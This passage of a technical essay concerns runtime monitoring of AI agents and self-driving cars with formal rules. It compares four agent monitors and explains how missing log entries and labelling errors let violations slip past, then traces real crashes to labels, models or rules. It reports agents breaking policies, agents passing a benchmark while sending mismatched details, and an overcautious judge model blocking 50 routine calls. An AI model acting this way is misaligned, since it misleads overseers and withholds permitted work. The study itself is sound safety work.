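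Events still need some interpretation, because an agent can read the same file through a dedicated tool, a shell command or one field of a larger request. The VIGIL system (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts all of these into events of one form, with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. Removing the part that extracts arguments from commands and scripts reduced the share of violations that VIGIL detected from 95.8% to 63.9%.

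VIGIL also treats any event missing from the log as if it did not happen. In one run, the agent called a script that wrote an archive and then deleted the original file, without the integrity check that the rules required between the two steps. The log contained only the call to the script, so VIGIL did not detect the violation. A gap in the log can also cause a false alarm. If an employee verified a customer by telephone but did not log it, the monitor would block a legitimate refund.

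The usual way to handle database facts is to have the agent look them up and treat the result as part of the log. The airline policy that He and colleagues formalised allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class or the customer has insurance. Their monitor reads these facts from the results of earlier calls, so it checks the policy against what the database contained at the time of the lookup, which may differ from what is true when the agent cancels.

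Rules that depend on a judgement, such as whether a user has consented, bring back the perception problem. ContrAgent has a proposition that is true when a message matches a text pattern, but a pattern is a poor test of consent. A search for "yes" would accept "yes, but not to that card" and miss "go ahead". A language model would do better on both, but it can make mistakes, and their effect on the rule has to be calculated as it would be for a camera. On a set of 571 agent records covering ten kinds of risk, ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe ones. Xiao and colleagues say that those it missed depended on meaning rather than procedure.

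MENTOR does use a language model as a labeller. The model reads the user's request and any tool output written in ordinary prose, and converts them into fixed labels. If the manual allows business class only for urgent trips, for instance, the labeller decides whether the user gave an urgent reason. Anand and colleagues kept the rules and the agent (the open model Qwen3) the same and changed only the labeller. The table gives the probability that three runs of a task all succeed:

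| Labeller | "Sneaky Sasquatch" tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| five other open models | 0.02–0.07 | 0.35–0.44 |

In the first set of tasks, the agent did much worse with a poor labeller than with no monitor, since without MENTOR it succeeded in all five runs on about a third of the tasks. In the retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference. The effect of labelling errors therefore depends heavily on how much of the rule set relies on the labels.

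As with videos, language models seem better suited to labelling than to judging a whole rule. For comparison, Anand and colleagues tested a language model that judged whether each call followed the manual, without any formula. On a flight-booking task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it required the user to confirm every action first, whereas the manual required confirmation only for certain actions. When Li and colleagues gave another language model the complete log of each run, it found 48 of 72 violations, while VIGIL found 69.

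*Toward Safe LLM Agents* classifies 38 studies by their stage in the process, when they check a plan and what formal basis they use, but it does not separate events from judgements, so it does not show which kind of proposition is most common in practice. Most propositions in the four systems described here are events or lookups, partly because of how the researchers chose the rules. For one benchmark of customer-service conversations, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 rules that they could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that needed facts from the database. Likewise, He and colleagues formalised only rules that a monitor can enforce from the log. A company's full policy may contain many more judgements than these sets of rules suggest.

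### Four systems and their results

In all four systems, a language model drafted at least some of the rules, but people checked them to different degrees.

| System | Who wrote the rules | How the system decides propositions |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL, Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, from the documents that accompany an agent's tools; software rejects rules that use terms absent from the run | actions, arguments, status and text patterns in the log |
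| ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues | a language model; people inspected the rules before use | calls, arguments, results, permissions and counters |
| MENTOR, Anand and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, in a loop of model-based agents that test the rules on example runs | calls and results, plus a labelling model for free text |
| Soteria, He and colleagues | a language model; the researchers then corrected the rules and added missing ones | calls, arguments and results, including whether one call's input came from another's output |

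The tests differ too much for a ranking:

| System | Test | Without the system | With the system | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs, 72 of them with violations | – | detects 69 of the 72 violations and flags 8 of the 80 clean runs | 4.38 s per run, of which 0.27 s is the check |
| ContrAgent | 280 customer-service tasks | completes 91% of permitted tasks; acts correctly on 32% of forbidden ones | 90%; 98% | 0.135 s per task |
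| MENTOR | 191 tasks in four domains, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent | succeeds in all five runs on 21–62% of tasks, depending on the domain | 40–77% | at most 1.2 cents per task for labelling |
| Soteria | 207 tasks from three benchmarks, four models | breaks a rule in 10–58% of tasks; completes 2–52% without breaking one | 0%; 9–90% | 1.7–6.7 times the cost on two benchmarks, less than the original cost on the third |

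Soteria's monitor blocks every call that would break one of 98 rules, and He et al. then count violations of the same 98 rules. Their result of zero violations shows that the monitor works as designed, but not whether any rules are missing or wrong. They found and corrected such errors while auditing their results.

The improvement in task success is less certain. Soteria has the agent write a plan first, and software checks the plan against the rules before the agent makes any calls. In five repeated trials with fewer attempts at planning, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini completed 50.8% of airline tasks without a violation and the best competing system completed 48.0%, but the margins of error overlapped. On the benchmark of file and document tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks when it was free to break rules and 18.6% with Soteria.

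In live tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, ContrAgent led to correct behaviour on 98% of forbidden tasks, but the same rules detected only 55% of the 95 unsafe runs when applied to recorded runs of that model. This difference is unexplained. The live tests do show an advantage over putting the rules in the agent's instructions. Instructions alone led to correct behaviour on 94% of forbidden tasks, but they also made the agent too cautious, and it completed only 64% of permitted ones. With a weaker model, instructions alone led to correct behaviour on only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent remained at 98%.

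VIGIL's test on 216 runs with published sets of tools produced 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one, an agent ran a company's deployment commands although the required check of the software version had not succeeded. In the separate set of labelled runs, some false alarms came from errors in the translation into logic. One document restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the generated rule omitted "bulk" and flagged a run in which an agent had moved a single appointment, which was correctly labelled as not a violation.

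MENTOR's results also depend on which model writes the formulas. On a set of office tasks, the Qwen3 agent had a 0.64 probability of succeeding in all three runs with formulas from Claude Opus 5, and 0.34 with formulas from a Claude Sonnet model.

All these counts depend on which rules the researchers include, as they did for the Atari games. Xiao and colleagues found no customer-service task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Almost all of its otherwise successful runs broke a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts with no violation rose from 0% to between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain.

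### What a recorded call establishes

The results for events might suggest that software makes grounding easy. Whether that is true of *verified* depends on what the shop means by it:

| Meaning of *verified* | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| the agent called the identity check | the log |
| the check returned a match | the log |
| the agent entered the details that the customer gave, and they match the owner of the order | the log, the conversation and the database |
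| the person in the conversation is the owner of the order | evidence from outside the software |

A benchmark for registering hospital patients shows how much these meanings can differ. The agent must look up details such as the patient's insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. Anand and colleagues found that the benchmark's simulated tool ignored its inputs and always returned the correct stored answer, and that the scoring program checked only outputs. In 68% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes for Qwen3, and 48% of those for Llama 3.1, the agent had called the registration tool with details that did not match the lookups. A proposition that was true whenever the tool reported success would have been true in all of these runs. MENTOR compares the tool's inputs with the earlier lookup results. With its text-based warnings switched on, none of the successful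 runs had such a mismatch.

A more exact proposition solves that problem because both values are in the log, but it does not help with the last row of the table. In a retail run that He and colleagues reproduce, the agent finds the customer's account with a tool that takes a name and a postal code. If a relative or former flatmate gave those details, the log would contain the same calls and results. The label "the check returned a match" would be correct, but the shop could still send the refund to the wrong person.

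The shop could require stronger evidence, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. The proposition would then mean that someone with access to the phone had entered the code. This is closer to what the shop wants but still a proxy, as the bumper switch was for *collision*. Soteria's guarantee also depends on accurate descriptions of its tools. The monitor can check that the identity tool returned "match", but the tool's implementation determines whether a match identifies the right person.

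The shop therefore cannot measure the error rate of *verified* from even a complete log. It would need independent evidence of who the customers were, such as reports from account owners of refunds they never requested.

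## Tracing a violation to the formula, the model or the labels

When something goes wrong in the warehouse, the engineers have to decide what to repair. The alarm rule may be badly written, or the robot may have failed to detect the alarm and need a better microphone. The engineers can narrow the search by running the monitor over the robot's log twice.

### Two replays of one log

The first replay uses the perceived labels, as the system recorded them. The second uses the true labels, which people assign afterwards from camera footage, the building's alarm log and any other evidence they trust. The formula and the robot's movements are the same in both, so any difference between the verdicts comes from the labels.

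The table applies this to four invented runs under the alarm rule, G(alarm → (¬zone W cleared)). The company has chosen L₁, which makes *zone* true only when the centre of the robot's base is over the line.

| What happens | Perceived labels | True labels | Verdicts (perceived / true) | Main suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The microphone misses the alarm, and the robot drives into the zone. | {}, {zone} | {alarm}, {zone} | satisfied / violated | the labeller, which missed the violation |
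| The robot detects the alarm but slides into the zone on a wet floor. | {alarm}, {zone} | {alarm}, {zone} | violated / violated | the policy, shield or environment model |
| The robot is in the zone when its software mistakes a forklift's horn for the alarm. | {alarm, zone} | {zone} | violated / satisfied | the labeller, which raised a false alarm |
| During an alarm, the robot waits with its forks over the line, and a worker trips over them. | {alarm}, {} | {alarm}, {} | satisfied / satisfied | the formula or a definition |

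In the second run, the engineers can compare what the robot did with what the shield's model allowed. If the model had no transition for sliding, the model is wrong. If it had one and the shield still didn't block the action, the shield's software may have a bug. But a probabilistic shield may be working correctly even when a violation occurs, because the company has accepted a small risk of violations. The engineers would have to count violations over many runs to tell whether they happen more often than the shield's guarantee allows.

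For the fourth run, the engineers can replay the log under L₂, which also counts the forks. As in the first section, this changes the verdict to "violated", so the definition is the problem. If no reasonable definition of the four propositions changes the verdict, the formula may contain a mistake, such as a missing G, or the rule may need another proposition.

The people assigning true labels should use the definition in force before the accident, and preferably should not know how the run ended. Someone who knows that a worker tripped over the forks will be tempted to label that step *zone*. The fourth run would then look like the first, and the company might replace a detector that had worked as specified.

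Comparing only the verdicts can also mislead. Suppose the robot detects the alarm in the loading bay, but its position estimate is off by a metre. The robot enters the zone while its software labels it as outside, and the estimate corrects itself one step later. The perceived labels are {alarm}, {}, {zone} and the true ones are {alarm}, {zone}, {zone}. Both replays show a violation, which suggests that the policy is at fault, even though a labelling error came first.

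The engineers should therefore find the first step at which the two traces differ, then run the controller again in a simulator with true labels. If the robot stays in the bay, the labelling error was necessary for the violation. The result of this third run is less certain than those of the two replays, because once the robot acts differently, the log no longer shows what would have happened next.

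### Tempe, 2018

The Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe kept a detailed log. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses that log to reconstruct how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Perceived class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
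| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

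One possible rule is "when a person is on course to cross the car's path, start braking for them within one second". Under the true labels, the car broke this rule several seconds before the impact, but under the perceived labels, its duty to brake began only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The procedure therefore traces the violation to the labeller for most of the approach. However, "on course to cross" depends on a prediction as well as a class, and the missing goal was a gap in the software's model of how people move. An investigator could reasonably classify that part as an error in the environment model.

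By the last 1.2 seconds, the software had recognised an imminent collision. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so it had programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, which is what it was set to do here. The car followed Uber's rule, so replaying the log against that rule would show no violation with either set of labels. This is the fourth case, in which the rule itself is wrong.

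The one-second delay probably made less difference than the late recognition. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph.

After the crash, Uber simulated it with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The newer software also predicted paths and handled emergencies differently, so the simulation does not show how much the labels alone mattered.

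The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the misclassification. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

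### The Cruise dragging incident, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

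The software tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until they collided. Their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the planning software did not consider how one would affect the Cruise car's own lane. The procedure therefore traces the first impact to the environment model, but correcting the model might not have prevented that impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand to avoid it, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane. It started 0.25 seconds beforehand.

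The dragging had another cause. The software used the last tracked position of an object to work out which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the laser scanners that supplied this position could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although she was in front of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car try to pull over.

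Suppose the rule is that after hitting a person head-on, the car must stop and not move again until a human releases it. The car satisfies this rule under the perceived labels but breaks it under the true ones, so the error is in the labels. A second label was wrong because, although the car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped, a map error kept the software from accepting the location.

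The software also classified the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. Improving only the pedestrian classifier would therefore not have fixed the fault.

The rule may also have been flawed. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would not have driven on after any such impact without checking. If the rule had required the car to stay put after hitting a person on any side, the mistake about the side would not have mattered. In its recall, Cruise described the defect as a problem with the response after a collision and told NHTSA that the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

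### Waymo cars and school buses, 2025–2026

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's driverless cars behave around stopped school buses. The company recalled its software that December. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had received 12 citations and caused no collisions, and a fix had reached every affected car by 17 November.

The best-documented case came after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

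1. A Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus.
2. Its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

The car broke the rule "do not pass a school bus while its signals are active" under the true labels, but not under the label that the assistant supplied. This is a missed violation caused by a person's wrong label. The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant gave that label. The assistant may have misjudged a clear picture or received a poor or outdated one, and the remedies would differ. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to automated driving.

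It would be wrong to extend this diagnosis to the other incidents. Austin's school district had documented 19 by the time Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about them. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency had found that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. Opening an inquiry does not establish that the fix was inadequate, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause either. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

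### Selected cases and combined causes

Two other Waymo recalls show why nobody should assume a failure lies in the labels. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane on a fast road and slowed but did not stop, so the fault was in the response. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo attributes collisions with chains and gates to how its software detected the object "or" how it responded, which leaves both possibilities open.

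None of these reports indicates that temporal-logic formulas governed the cars. The rules in this section are reconstructions, and a different rule can give a different diagnosis, as the last 1.2 seconds in Tempe show.

The cases are also a selected sample. Investigations tend to follow a death, a video or a series of citations. Austin's buses, for example, carry cameras that photograph cars passing them illegally. Regulators rarely learn of a missed label that hurts nobody and isn't caught on camera, and they don't learn of most false alarms. The incidents therefore can't show what share of failures comes from labelling.

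Even a single incident may have causes that can't be separated. Exponent wrote that it could not assign a single root cause to the San Francisco crash, though it was working for Cruise, with data that Cruise supplied, and the public copy of its analysis has many redactions. In Tempe, correct labels, earlier braking or an attentive operator might each have changed the outcome, so the death has no single cause.

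### What the log must contain

The two replays require a log of what the system perceived and how it chose its actions, not just a video of the outcome.

| Record | What investigators can determine from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| raw sensor data, continuing well after the event | the true labels | A camera on the Cruise car recorded the woman's legs, although the software was not tracking her. |
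| every perceived label, with its time, score and source | when a label went wrong, and whether it came from a sensor, a map or a person | In Austin, the wrong answer came from a remote assistant. |
| the model's predictions | whether something happened that the model had ruled out | Uber's software predicted that the woman would stay still or move along the next lane. |
| actions proposed, blocked and carried out | whether the policy, the shield or a design rule determined the action | Uber's data show when the one-second delay began and ended. |
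| versions of the software, map, formula and definitions | which rule applied, and what a rerun should use | Uber reran the Tempe crash with a later version of its software. |

The log of the remote assistant's answer should include the image the assistant saw and the time it arrived. Clocks also need to agree closely. In Tempe, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the car began its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

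A recording that ends too early can omit the most important part of an incident. On the night of the San Francisco crash, the longest video Cruise's staff initially had was 14 seconds long and ended before the dragging. Shortly after midnight, they drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. The full 45-second video, available later that night, showed the car moving again.

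The system also needs a rule for which data to keep. If the warehouse robot saves detailed records only when its monitor reports a violation, it will keep the run with the forklift's horn and delete the one with the missed alarm. The engineers should also save data whenever an independent source, such as the building's alarm system or a worker, reports something, and keep a random sample of runs in which nothing seemed to happen. People can then label the sample by hand to look for violations that the robot's labels missed.
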